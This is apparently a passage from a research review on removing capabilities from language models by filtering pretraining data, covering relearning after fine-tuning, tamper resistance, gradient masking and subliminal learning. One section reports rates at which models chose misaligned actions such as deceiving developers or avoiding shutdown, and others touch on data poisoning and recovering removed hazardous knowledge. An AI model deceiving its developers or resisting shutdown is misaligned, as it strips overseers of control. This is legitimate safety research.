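O'Brien and colleagues list other limits in the version they published in 2026. They studied models of only one size, trained only on text and without the usual fine-tuning for conversation. They also covered only one subject and tested it only with multiple-choice questions. The test also favours their filter, because the labelled papers that supplied the filter's keywords include those used to write the test questions. A developer without such a collection of papers would probably do worse at removing a subject.

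### Why Anthropic's filter left two thirds

In Anthropic's filtering study, Chen and colleagues got a much smaller drop. With their weapons filter, accuracy on multiple-choice questions from WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. With chance at 25%, the retained fraction is

R = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

Chen and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions and did not remove the guessable ones. Their result should therefore be compared with the score of O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model on all the multiple-choice questions, which gives an R of 0.54. The completion scores in *Deep Ignorance* gave an R close to zero, but they come from a different kind of test, so they need not contradict Chen and colleagues' result.

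The remaining difference of 0.13 is small enough that it could be partly or even wholly due to chance. Chen and colleagues give an error of ±0.4 points for each score. If these are standard errors, their R is uncertain by about 0.06. O'Brien and colleagues' figure is uncertain by about the same amount, because their test had only 1,273 questions.

Clues in the answer options could also matter more in Anthropic's study because its unfiltered model scored so close to chance. If clues added three points both before and after filtering, the part of the score that came from knowledge would have fallen from 5.7 points to 2.8, giving an R of 0.49 instead of 0.67. The same three points would barely change the result for O'Brien and colleagues, whose unfiltered model scored almost 28 points above chance on the full test.

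The filters differed too. Chen and colleagues used a classifier that scores each document for harmfulness, and they could adjust how much it removed by moving the threshold. They chose a threshold at which they found no significant drop in any harmless ability they tested, including answering chemistry and biology questions. Their figure of two thirds applies to that threshold, and a stricter one might have removed more of the harmful knowledge but done more damage to harmless abilities. O'Brien and colleagues instead deliberately removed more documents than necessary.

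Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier can do well on labelled examples and still make a poor filter. They tested six kinds of classifier on documents written by language models, because they had no labelled real ones. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large language model, prompted to flag harmful content. Its F1 score was 0.96, where 1 is perfect, but it was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. They instead scanned everything with a small fine-tuned model that scored 0.94, and in one version added Claude as a second check. Models trained on the data from this two-step filter did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest this happened because real web documents differed too much from the artificial ones in the classifier test. They used the small model alone for their main result.

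Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies thus comes from the form of the test. Nobody has tested Anthropic's filtered models on completion questions, or trained models of the same size with each filter, so it is unclear how much the choice of filter contributed.

### Answering from a supplied passage

A model that lacks a fact may still be able to use it when someone provides it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 new multiple-choice questions, each based on the summary of one of the labelled papers. The models answered from memory in the closed-book version and with the summary in the prompt in the open-book version.

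The filtered models scored near chance on the closed-book questions but almost as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book ones. Filtering removed facts but not the ability to read a technical passage and answer questions about it, which the models could learn from scientific writing on any subject.

This limits what filtering can achieve for a model connected to a search engine, because the model can look up what was removed from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could also use such a search tool directly, so the model might add little. They also suggest that a company running a filtered model on its own servers could give approved users access to a database of the removed material, while everyone else gets only the model.

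O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking partly solved the problem of open-book questions. This method, applied after pretraining, scrambles a model's internal activity when the target subject comes up. Filtered models with circuit breaking did poorly even when the prompt contained the answer. But the protection failed when they combined further training on the subject with open-book questions.

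### Further training on the deleted subject

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can continue training it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore trained their models on the labelled papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models' scores rose but were still noticeably below the unfiltered model's at the end. Models protected only by circuit breaking recovered after a small fraction of this training, which fits a wider pattern of fast relearning after unlearning.

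One would expect recovery to be slow if the filtered models had to learn the subject from the beginning. In the blog post, O'Brien and colleagues call this slow recovery resistance rather than robustness, since they do not expect a filtered model to withstand unlimited training on good data. Three hundred million tokens is only about 0.06% of the tokens used in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that running a few thousand more steps would cost very little, but they think obtaining suitable text would be a greater obstacle, and mention that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

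How fast a model recovers depends heavily on what is measured. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models with up to about a billion parameters on educational web pages, after removing the pages that a classifier ranked as most medical, which held 20% of all tokens. They then trained these filtered models on medical papers and counted how many tokens each needed to predict unseen medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. The largest needed only about 100,000.

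O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had not caught up after 3,000 times as much text. One likely reason is that predicting the next word of a medical paper depends a lot on style, common phrases and standard structure, which a model can pick up quickly, while answering a question about a specific finding requires knowing that finding. The models, subjects and filters also differed, so the ratio of 3,000 doesn't measure anything in particular.

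Glarou and Jaggi then kept the same filtered corpus but changed the training. After every 50 ordinary steps, they added one step on some of the removed medical pages, adjusting the weights in the opposite direction from usual so that the model became worse at predicting those pages. The largest model trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as the model trained with filtering alone. (Token-level filtering, the method of *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), roughly doubled the number.) Missing documents cannot explain the 20-fold difference, since both models had learned from the same filtered corpus. Recovery time evidently depends on how training leaves the weights, as well as on what the model has had a chance to learn.

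### When recovery speed misleads

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) make this argument against *Deep Ignorance* in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Two models can have different weights and still give identical answers to every prompt. Further training changes the weights, so it can progress faster from one set than from the other.

Rosati and colleagues compared O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models in short training runs, with three repetitions of each. When both models were in their original form, the filtered one learned the subject more slowly, as O'Brien and colleagues had reported. Rosati and colleagues also tested the effect of storing a model's function in a different form, without adding or removing any knowledge. When they changed only the filtered model in this way, it learned the training questions almost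 as well as the unfiltered model in the same time. When they changed only the unfiltered model, it became the slower of the two.

Slow recovery therefore does not, by itself, measure how much information is missing. Rosati and colleagues also argue this mathematically, using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. They describe a very small model whose weights contain no information about the deleted data, but which still learns the deleted task perfectly in a single update because the way it represents its input already suits the task. A filtered language model is much more complicated, but it too might have learned from neighbouring subjects most of what it needs to pick up the missing one quickly.

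At one point, Rosati and colleagues go further, writing that filtering may give little or no resistance once the form of storage is taken into account. Their experiments support this only weakly. The runs lasted fewer than 300 updates, compared with 10,000 in *Deep Ignorance*, and the filtered model still finished somewhat behind the unfiltered one on questions not used in training. In their discussion, they write more cautiously that the result limits what anyone can certify, not the usefulness of filtering.

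Changing how a model is stored doesn't change its answers, so the scores from before any further training are unaffected. The strongly filtered model would still score 24.4% on the completion questions, and that score is the more direct evidence that the knowledge was missing.

Another of O'Brien and colleagues' results survives, at least in part. They trained their models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the target subject. Such articles cannot supply the missing facts, whatever form the model is stored in, so any improvement has to come from knowledge already in the weights. Models protected only by circuit breaking quickly recovered their scores, while the filtered models did not improve at all. Rosati and colleagues did not repeat this test with the models in a different form, and doing so might have revealed some hidden knowledge. But a model trained without the documents has no obvious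 source of hidden knowledge, apart from whatever the filter missed or the model inferred.

### Why filtering toxic text can backfire

Filtering has worked less well for toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two 2025 studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, that removed toxic or otherwise harmful text from pretraining data. After safety fine-tuning, the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behaviour than unfiltered models with the same fine-tuning. Both groups suggested that a model may need some exposure to harmful behaviour to learn to avoid it. For example, a model that has seen almost no insults may have trouble learning from fine-tuning what to refuse.

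O'Brien and colleagues ran their own tests on two of Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter models, one filtered and one unfiltered. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain to give harmful answers. When a prompt contained examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, the filtered model was considerably more likely than the unfiltered one to follow those examples.

To explain why the biology results differ, they use the hypothesis described earlier, that filtering works for precise facts but not for propensities, which need no particular knowledge. They think the idea that bad data can help, proposed by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, applies only to propensities.

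Their evidence did not isolate this difference. The biology experiments tested, before any safety training, whether a model knew an answer, while the toxicity experiments tested whether safety training held up under pressure. A filter could make a model less toxic but also make later safety training less effective, and the toxicity tests would measure only the combined effect. The toxicity models were also about a quarter the size of the biology models, and the filters targeted very different material. A clean comparison would use one set of models, filter a body of facts from the training data of some and a type of behaviour from the data of others, and test both groups before and after the same safety training.

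### A propensity that filtering did reduce

*Alignment Pretraining*, a 2026 study co-authored by O'Brien, comes closer to this. The researchers used the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* as a baseline and trained a second model with the same architecture on data with most discussion of AI systems removed. A keyword filter flagged 9.3% of the documents in the main pretraining data, about the same share as the strong biology filter had flagged. The researchers replaced these with other documents to keep the amount of training the same.

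Each test question described a situation in which an AI assistant had to choose between an action acceptable to its developers and a misaligned one, such as deceiving them or avoiding being shut down. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions, basing some on articles about AI safety and others on textbook chapters. The researchers also trained models with added artificial documents in which AI systems chose well or badly in situations like those in the article questions. These documents made up about 1% of the data, and the researchers wrote none for the textbook questions.

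| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, with added stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, with added stories of aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Filtering cut the rate of misaligned choices by about a third on one set of questions and by almost half on the other. Filtering can therefore partly remove a propensity, contrary to the simplest version of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis. R has no natural zero here, because a model with no leaning either way might choose the misaligned action half the time or hardly ever. But the reduction is not obviously smaller than the one the biology filters produced on multiple-choice questions.

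Adding documents worked much better than removing them. The filtered model's training data contained very little about AI systems in difficult situations, while the data with added positive stories included many accounts of an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it. Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning data, where rewriting the answers in selected examples changed behaviour far more than deleting the examples.

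The results after fine-tuning also lend some support to Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues. The researchers gave all four models the same further training in helpfulness and safety. The model trained on extra stories about misaligned AI then made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model, although it had made more on the article questions before fine-tuning. The stories may have given it a clearer representation of the bad behaviour, which made that behaviour easier for fine-tuning to suppress. However, the researchers trained only one model of each kind, and the test's simple two-way choices may not predict what a model would do in a longer task.

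These choices may depend on descriptions more than most propensities do. A model asked what an AI assistant would do can draw on what it has read about AI assistants, and a keyword filter can find most of that text. Toxic language is different because hostility and contempt occur in novels, news reports, forum arguments and many other kinds of writing. Complying with requests is similar, since a model can learn it from almost any text in which someone asks for something and gets it. This would fit Jiao and colleagues' finding that most of the unsafe behaviour remained in a model that had never seen the unsafe conversations.

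It may therefore be more useful to distinguish capabilities by how concentrated their supporting documents are. This is already O'Brien and colleagues' reason for expecting filtering to remove knowledge. The documents behind knowledge are usually concentrated, but a well-known fact can be so widespread that a filter has to remove a large part of the corpus to reach it. Kandpal and colleagues found this when filtering out the documents for a few hundred quiz questions removed almost a third of C4. Conversely, a tendency can come mainly from one recognisable body of text, as seems to be the case for choices about how an AI should behave.

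## What a filter misses

Even when most documents on a subject are in one place, some material about it appears elsewhere. A cookery page may explain food poisoning, for example, or a novel may quote a line of French. The simplest reason a model can still have a capability after the documents behind it are deleted is that the filter misses material like this. Two early cases come from translation.

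### French inside English pages

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on about eight million web documents after removing pages that were not in English. To their surprise, it could still translate a little French. They gave it a few example translations in the prompt and scored its output with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. It scored 11.5 from French into English and 5 from English into French. The French-to-English score beat several systems designed to learn translation without translated examples, although the best such system scored 33.5. The English-to-French score was slightly worse than that of replacing each word using a bilingual word list.

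A language detector then found about 10 megabytes of French in the 40 gigabytes of training text, or one part in 4,000. Some of it was inside English pages. In one, a speaker dislikes the word "perfume" and finds "parfum" somewhat better. Another is a news report that quotes a politician's French post and then translates it. A filter that classifies whole pages will keep both, since they are plainly English. They are also unusually good material for learning French, because the French appears next to its meaning.

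GPT-2 could already write English, so to translate from French it only had to recognise enough words to guess the sentence. This may be why, with so little French in its training data, it translated into English much better than into French. But Radford and colleagues did not train a second model without the 10 megabytes of French, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the score came from them. Many French words resemble their English equivalents, and a model might guess those without having seen any French.

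### Removing PaLM's accidental translations

Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, trained models with and without accidental bilingual text. They first searched the training data of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, for passages that mixed English with any of 44 other languages. They found that 1.4% of passages were bilingual and 0.34% contained at least one sentence together with its translation. PaLM had trained on more than 30 million of these translated pairs.

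Briakou and colleagues trained a small dedicated French-to-English system on 3.3 million of these pairs, and it scored 37.3 BLEU. A system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard translation dataset scored 38.1.

They then trained general language models with one billion and eight billion parameters on samples of PaLM's data. They first removed the passages containing translations, which made up 0.5% of the training examples, then all other bilingual text, and finally everything their tools had not classed as English. Each time they replaced the removed text with other text, so every model trained on the same amount. The table shows BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English with no examples in the prompt. R is the retained fraction, counting chance performance as zero.

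| Training data | 1 billion parameters | R | 8 billion parameters | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 1.00 | 24.0 | 1.00 |
| No translations | 5.1 | 0.41 | 22.2 | 0.93 |
| No bilingual text | 3.9 | 0.31 | 22.4 | 0.93 |
| English only | 1.1 | 0.09 | 17.3 | 0.72 |

The smaller model lost more than half its score when half a percent of its data went. The larger one hardly noticed, and it kept almost three quarters of its score when trained on supposedly English text alone. (Briakou and colleagues also tested the models with five examples in the prompt, but the scores they print for the last two conditions are identical in every group of languages, which looks like a copying error.)

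The larger English-only model could translate only from languages written in the Latin alphabet. Briakou and colleagues suggest that it used foreign text the language detector had mistaken for English, which would be leakage, or similarities between languages that share a script, which is closer to recomposition. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations because the researchers were trying to remove only most of each kind of text.

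### Filtering tokens instead of documents

If a document filter misses a French phrase on an English page, the obvious fix is to remove the phrase and keep the rest of the page. Rathi and Radford tested this approach in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, where they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping everything else, including closely related biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous capabilities.

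Whole documents are a poor unit for filtering. In one corpus of educational web pages, a classifier found medical tokens in about 77% of the documents. A second classifier, which judged whole documents, flagged only 18% as medical, and only half the tokens in those were medical. Removing the flagged documents would therefore have left in the corpus at least 59% of the original documents that contained some medical material, while half of the removed text would not have been medical.

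Labelling individual tokens by hand would take too long, so Rathi and Radford derived the labels from another language model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity down into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They picked 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. A token also counted if it activated one feature and was next to a token already labelled, which let the label spread from "catheter" to the rest of "insert the catheter". They then trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens and ran it on the whole corpus.

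Once the classifier has flagged a token, the filter can either mask its loss or remove it. With loss masking, the model still reads the token as context but isn't trained to predict it. With removal, a meaningless placeholder replaces the token, so the model never sees it. Masking keeps sentences intact, but the model may learn something about medical words from using them to predict the words around them. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

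### How to calculate compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford compared the filters by compute slowdown, the ratio C / C′. C is the compute used to train a filtered model, and C′ is the compute at which an unfiltered model would have the same loss on medical papers. They read C′ off a curve of loss against compute for unfiltered models of different sizes.

A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained without the filtered medical documents predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation. When the filter removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, the resulting model did no better than an unfiltered one trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation.

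Bringing the filtered model level with an unfiltered one of its own size would take far more than 7,000 times the computation. To see why, suppose that loss falls in proportion to C^−0.10 without filtering and C^−0.05 with it, where C is the computation used in training, and that the curves start together at C = 1. These exponents are invented, but the real curve was also flatter for filtered models. At C = 10⁶, the filtered model's loss is 10^−0.3. The unfiltered curve reaches that loss at 10³, so the slowdown is 1,000. But the unfiltered model trained with 10⁶ has a loss of 10^−0.6, which the filtered curve reaches only at 10¹², a million times as much computation.

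In general, if the exponents are a without filtering and b with it, then C′ = C^(b/a), and

slowdown = C / C′ = C^(1 − b/a)

The slowdown grows with C whenever b is smaller than a, so a flatter curve and a slowdown that rises with scale are the same finding.

The figure of 7,000 is less certain than the figure of 30. Rathi and Radford increased training text in proportion to model size, so computation grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. Shrinking the model from 1.8 billion parameters to 61 million therefore cuts computation about 900-fold, while a 7,000-fold cut corresponds to a model of about 22 million parameters. If 61 million was the smallest unfiltered model in the comparison, they must have extended the curve beyond their measurements to get 7,000.

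### Exams and free answers

Loss on medical papers is a slightly unfair test, because token filtering acts directly on the loss during training. Rathi and Radford therefore also gave their largest models multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. All the filtered models scored close to chance on both. Scores in science and technology outside biology and medicine did not noticeably fall, but token filtering slightly reduced biology scores.

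Exam scores differed little between the filters, but written answers to common health questions differed more. Another language model judged these answers. Token filtering made correct ones at least ten times rarer (the paper gives both tenfold and "up to" twentyfold), while document filtering had a smaller effect.

One question was how adults usually get botulism, a form of poisoning most often caused by contaminated food. The document-filtered model gave food poisoning from bacteria such as *Salmonella* as the cause. That is wrong but on the right topic, as one might expect if many passing mentions of food-borne illness had survived the filter. The model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as the causes.

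Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that trains a finished model until its internal activity on the deleted subject resembles noise. They fine-tuned each 1.8-billion-parameter model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. The RMU model started out much worse than the filtered models but needed the fewest tokens to catch up. The document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many, the one with loss masking three times as many and the one with token removal 13 times as many. Rosati and colleagues' objection to using recovery speed as a measure of missing knowledge applies here too, but not to the exam scores and written answers, which were collected before any such retraining.

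Filtering out medical text did not make refusals harder to teach, although filtering out toxic text sometimes had. After fine-tuning on examples of refusing medical questions, the model with token removal refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model had trouble telling medical questions from ordinary requests and refused both at similar rates. Rathi and Radford think that a model with token removal only has to distinguish words it has trained on from words it hasn't. Recognising toxic text is harder because the same words also appear in harmless text.

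### What label errors cost

Token filtering depends on accurate labels, and the best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. To see how much labeling errors matter, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels and trained new models with up to 521 million parameters. Flipping 10% of the labels raises the share that are wrong from 11% to about 19%, because a few of the flips correct existing mistakes.

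The slowdown fell steeply when the error rate rose slightly from its lowest level, then flattened out once the labels were already bad. This would make sense if a model learns a lot from a little medical text and less and less from further text. Filtering that began only after 40% of training was also about ten times less effective than filtering from the start.

A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold, which removes nearly all the medical text but also much harmless text. Larger models trained on such data came close to the best combination of predicting medical text poorly and general text well, because they could learn the general material from what remained. However, every model lost some general ability.

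Random flips probably do less harm to filtering than a real filter's mistakes. They scatter the missed tokens across the whole subject, whereas a real classifier may miss an entire category, such as papers in Portuguese or patients' slang for drugs. The missed documents would then cover related material, and the model could learn that part of the subject well.

### Larger models and the few samples that slip through

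The slowdown kept growing as models went from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, with both document and token filtering. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a much larger model might learn a dangerous capability from the few samples that get past the filter, or from a few examples in a prompt. They call for measurements on models with more than seven billion parameters.

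Briakou and colleagues' results already look like such a reversal. Removing the translations cut their smaller model's score by 59% and their larger model's by 7%. The scores also give a rough limit on the slowdown. Both models trained on the same amount of text, so the larger one used about eight times as much computation. It scored 17.3 when trained on English only, more than the 12.5 the smaller model scored with all the data. Filtering therefore slowed the larger model by a factor of less than eight for this skill.

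Much of the difference probably comes from which capability was tested. Translating into English depends mostly on a good command of English, which the filtering didn't remove and which improves with model size, while answering questions about drug doses or symptoms requires particular facts. The translation study also tested only two model sizes, and its larger models had relatively little training for their size, so it can't establish a trend even for translation.

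Larger filtered models can still get better at the subject even as the slowdown rises. In the invented example, the filtered model's loss keeps falling as computation grows, but more slowly than the unfiltered model's. If a dangerous task requires a fixed amount of knowledge, a large enough filtered model could learn that much while its slowdown is still rising.

Larger corpora make the problem worse if the filter misses a constant share of the subject. Suppose a corpus states a fact 400 times and a filter catches 98% of the statements, leaving eight. In a corpus ten times as large, the same filter would leave 80. Going by Lu and Zhang's experiments, a small model would rarely retain a fact from eight mentions but might well learn it from 80, and a larger model might need fewer. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) make a related argument in *Beyond Data Filtering*, based on a data poisoning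 study by Souly and colleagues in which the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. A developer of larger models would therefore need an increasingly accurate filter for the same protection.

Rathi and Radford's filter also depended on medical labels from models far more capable than the ones they trained on the filtered data. A developer training the most capable model of its time has no stronger model to supply such labels.

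The measured trend covers one subject and models of at most 1.8 billion parameters. *Deep Ignorance* used larger models, but they were all the same size, so it can't show a trend across model sizes.

### Steering missed text into removable weights

Shilov and colleagues try to reduce the effect of the documents a filter misses. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves a small part of the network for the subject to be deleted. They train the network on everything, including the forget set, and then delete that part.

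The method divides the training data into three groups according to how sure the classifier is:

- Text labelled as belonging to the subject changes only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as safe passes through the network with the reserved weights switched off, so the model learns to manage without them.
- Unlabelled text trains the whole network in the usual way.

The missed documents are in the third group. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in the subject, the model relies mostly on them whenever it comes up, so an unlabelled document on the subject mainly changes those weights too. Shilov and colleagues checked this by measuring how strongly test documents would change each part of a trained network with no masking applied. Documents on the subject affected the reserved weights much more strongly than other documents did.

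Their first test used simple children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set. They trained models of up to 64 million parameters and deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. To measure how much of it got into the rest of the network, they estimated how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to be as good at Spanish as that part of the network. With a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, or 144 million tokens, an ordinary model would need 965,000 to match the largest model. Dividing 965,000 by 144 million gives a leakage rate of about 0.007. For ordinary filtering the rate is 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns from every missed document in full.

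The largest model's rate stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Larger models had lower rates across sizes from 8 million to 64 million parameters. If this trend continued, it would counteract the risk that larger models learn more from the text a filter misses. But 64 million parameters is about where Rathi and Radford's range of model sizes begins, and Spanish is unusually easy to isolate because so many of its words never occur in English.

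The second test was more realistic. Shilov and colleagues trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia and tried to delete biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. They used labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, which gave each article only one topic, so plenty of biology remained in articles labelled as something else. They compared their method, selective gradient masking, with a weak filter that removed the biology articles and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general ability, the model trained with masking was worse at biology than either filtered model. It also kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model did.

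Because this model did train on biology, some of the knowledge could have stayed hidden in the remaining weights. To check, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on biology until it matched an unfiltered one.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to match the unfiltered model |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

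The masked model recovered no faster than one that had never trained on the biology articles, which suggests that little biology knowledge had stayed hidden in it. But its advantage over the weak filter was small, and may be partly because the masked model was slightly worse in general.

The method needs about 5% or 6% more computation to reach the same general ability. In the Spanish test, a model whose filter missed 1% of the Spanish was about as good at English after 80% of its training as the masked model was at the end of its own. In return, a developer gets two models from one training run, a complete one for trusted users and another without the subject. Shilov and colleagues measured only how well their models predicted text, because models this small cannot answer difficult biology questions even when nothing has been removed. It is therefore unknown whether the method would remove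 a capability that a useful model has.

### Traits carried by unrelated data

All these methods assume that somebody can recognise at least part of the supporting material. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a case where nobody could, which they called subliminal learning. In the experiment, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains, a "teacher" model with some trait, such as an obsession with cats, continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything besides numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. In some cases, the student names the cat as its favourite animal much more often than before.

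The number lists are supporting documents for the trait, but nobody would connect them with cats by searching for keywords or by reading them. More generally, Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely required the teacher and student to start from the same pretrained weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) summarises their explanation. When two models start from the same weights, a training step that makes the student's outputs more like the teacher's also moves its weights toward the teacher's. The student can then pick up more from the teacher than how it continues numbers. If the student starts from different weights, there is no reason to expect the same step to move them toward the teacher's.

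Later experiments give conflicting results on how strict this condition is. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried to pass on three animal preferences in both directions between Qwen and OLMo, two unrelated model families. The student did not name the animal noticeably more often than before in any of the six cases. But *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a weak effect with far more data. After training on a million number lists from a Qwen model that preferred cats, a Llama student named the cat in a few percent of its answers, compared with none out of 1,000 before. A Qwen student trained on the same lists did so in 57% to 80%. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* finds that teacher and student need not share starting weights, training data, size or architecture, although its experiments used models straight out of pretraining,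 not chat models.

The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues got it only when they fine-tuned with low-rank adapters, which freeze the original weights and train a small addition to them. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. In one test, a student named the wolf in 50% of its answers when the prompt began with the same standard instructions as in training, and in 13% without them. Before training, the figure was 9%. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, however, found that the effect does not require low-rank adapters.

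Skills, as well as propensities such as a fondness for wolves, can pass from one model to another through unrelated data. *Beyond Owls* (2026) used a teacher model that could count the letters in words with 97.6% accuracy. A student with the same base model was trained on the teacher's answers to everyday requests unrelated to letter counting. A control trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6% at counting letters. The student did better than the control but remained far below the teacher. A student from another model family scored 9.5%, about the same as its own control.

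If a shared base model is necessary, or nearly so, the danger is small when a developer filters out a subject and pretrains from scratch, because the new model starts from fresh random weights. The danger is greater in fine-tuning. A developer might delete every unsafe conversation from a fine-tuning set but keep thousands of harmless answers that another copy of the same base model wrote after training on those conversations. Some of the unsafe tendency could return through those answers.

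Such influence can sometimes be detected. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes an earlier finding that the effect depends on a small number of tokens, at positions where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly prevented the transfer. But finding them requires comparing the teacher with a second one that lacks the trait, and a developer who gathers text from the web rarely knows which model wrote it.

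## How much related data must go as well

A filter that caught all the text on a subject would still leave related text, and a model might rebuild the capability from that. To test this, experimenters delete data in stages, as in the bridge example. They train one model without the direct examples, then another without the related text as well.

Most of these experiments are about grammar, because a program that labels parts of speech can find nearly every sentence containing a particular construction. No search is that thorough for a subject like medicine. Linguists call sentences that contain a construction "direct evidence" for it, and other text from which a learner can infer the rule "indirect evidence". A model with only indirect evidence has to learn the rule by recomposition.

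### A rare construction and its relatives

In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. They trained 12-layer language models on BabyLM, a public collection of about 100 million tokens. They searched its 11.5 million utterances and found the construction in 2,448 of them, or 0.02%. They removed those utterances and repeated other sentences to keep the amount of training the same. Each result is an average over three models.

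The test had 2,027 phrases that were not in the training data, each with four corrupted versions. One version swapped the adjective and the number, and the other three each left out the article, the adjective or the number. A model got an item right only if it scored the proper phrase above all four. Models trained on all the data were right about 70% of the time, and models trained without the construction were right 47% of the time.

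Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, which gives a retained fraction R of 0.64. That baseline treats the four comparisons as independent 50/50 guesses, but they all involve the same correct phrase. A model that ranked the five versions at random would put the correct phrase first 20% of the time, and using that as chance gives an R of 0.54. Either way, more than half of the above-chance score survived.

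Leakage is an unlikely explanation. On a final hand-labelled sample, the search found 17 of 18 examples, and the one it missed seems to have been a typing error. Misra and Mahowald also simulated a search that had missed 300 examples, by replacing 300 of the phrases with a word order English doesn't allow, such as "a five beautiful days". The results hardly changed, so these models learn very little from a few hundred stray examples. When all the phrases were replaced with the order "five beautiful a days", models trained on that false order scored only 37% on it, while models that had never seen the real order scored 47% on the real one.

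The next step was to delete the relatives as well. Here Misra and Mahowald did not use accuracy but a score that compares the probability of a phrase with what the frequencies of its words would predict. For a phrase of n tokens it is

score = (1/n) · log(p from the model / p from word frequencies)

Deleting 15,781 phrases like "the usual forty dollars fine" made almost no difference, even though they contain the same sequence of adjective, number and plural noun. Deleting the 62,744 phrases that treat a plural quantity as a single thing, such as "a few plums" or "six months is a long time", made the unseen construction 36.5% less likely on average. These phrases were about 26 times as common as the direct examples. Another large drop came from deleting 571,874 items so that adjectives no longer followed "a" or "an" more often than numbers did. Deleting the same amount of text at random reduced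 the likelihood less in both cases.

The relatives mattered less when the 2,448 direct examples stayed in the data. The hints about the bridges were redundant in the same way.

### Removing the evidence for many rules

One odd construction could be a special case. *Filtered Corpus Training* (Patil and colleagues, 2024) removed the direct evidence for 15 grammatical rules, one rule at a time. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which reused the set-up, reports that the corpus was a random 80% of about three million sentences from English Wikipedia and that the models had about 67 million parameters. Each test item pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, and the model is right if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. With nothing removed, the models in *Filtered Corpus Training* scored between 33% and 96%,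 depending on the rule.

The filters removed from fewer than one sentence in 10,000 to 18% of the corpus. Patil and colleagues preferred removing too much to removing too little. Even so, Dai and colleagues describe the effects as generally modest.

Some of this may be leakage. For three of the rules, the filter removed the construction only where it contained words from the test. For example, the filter for "this sketch" versus "this sketches" left "those products" in the data because "products" was not a test word. Sentences like that are direct examples of the rule, so a model that applies it to new nouns has generalised from one word to another, not from one construction to another.

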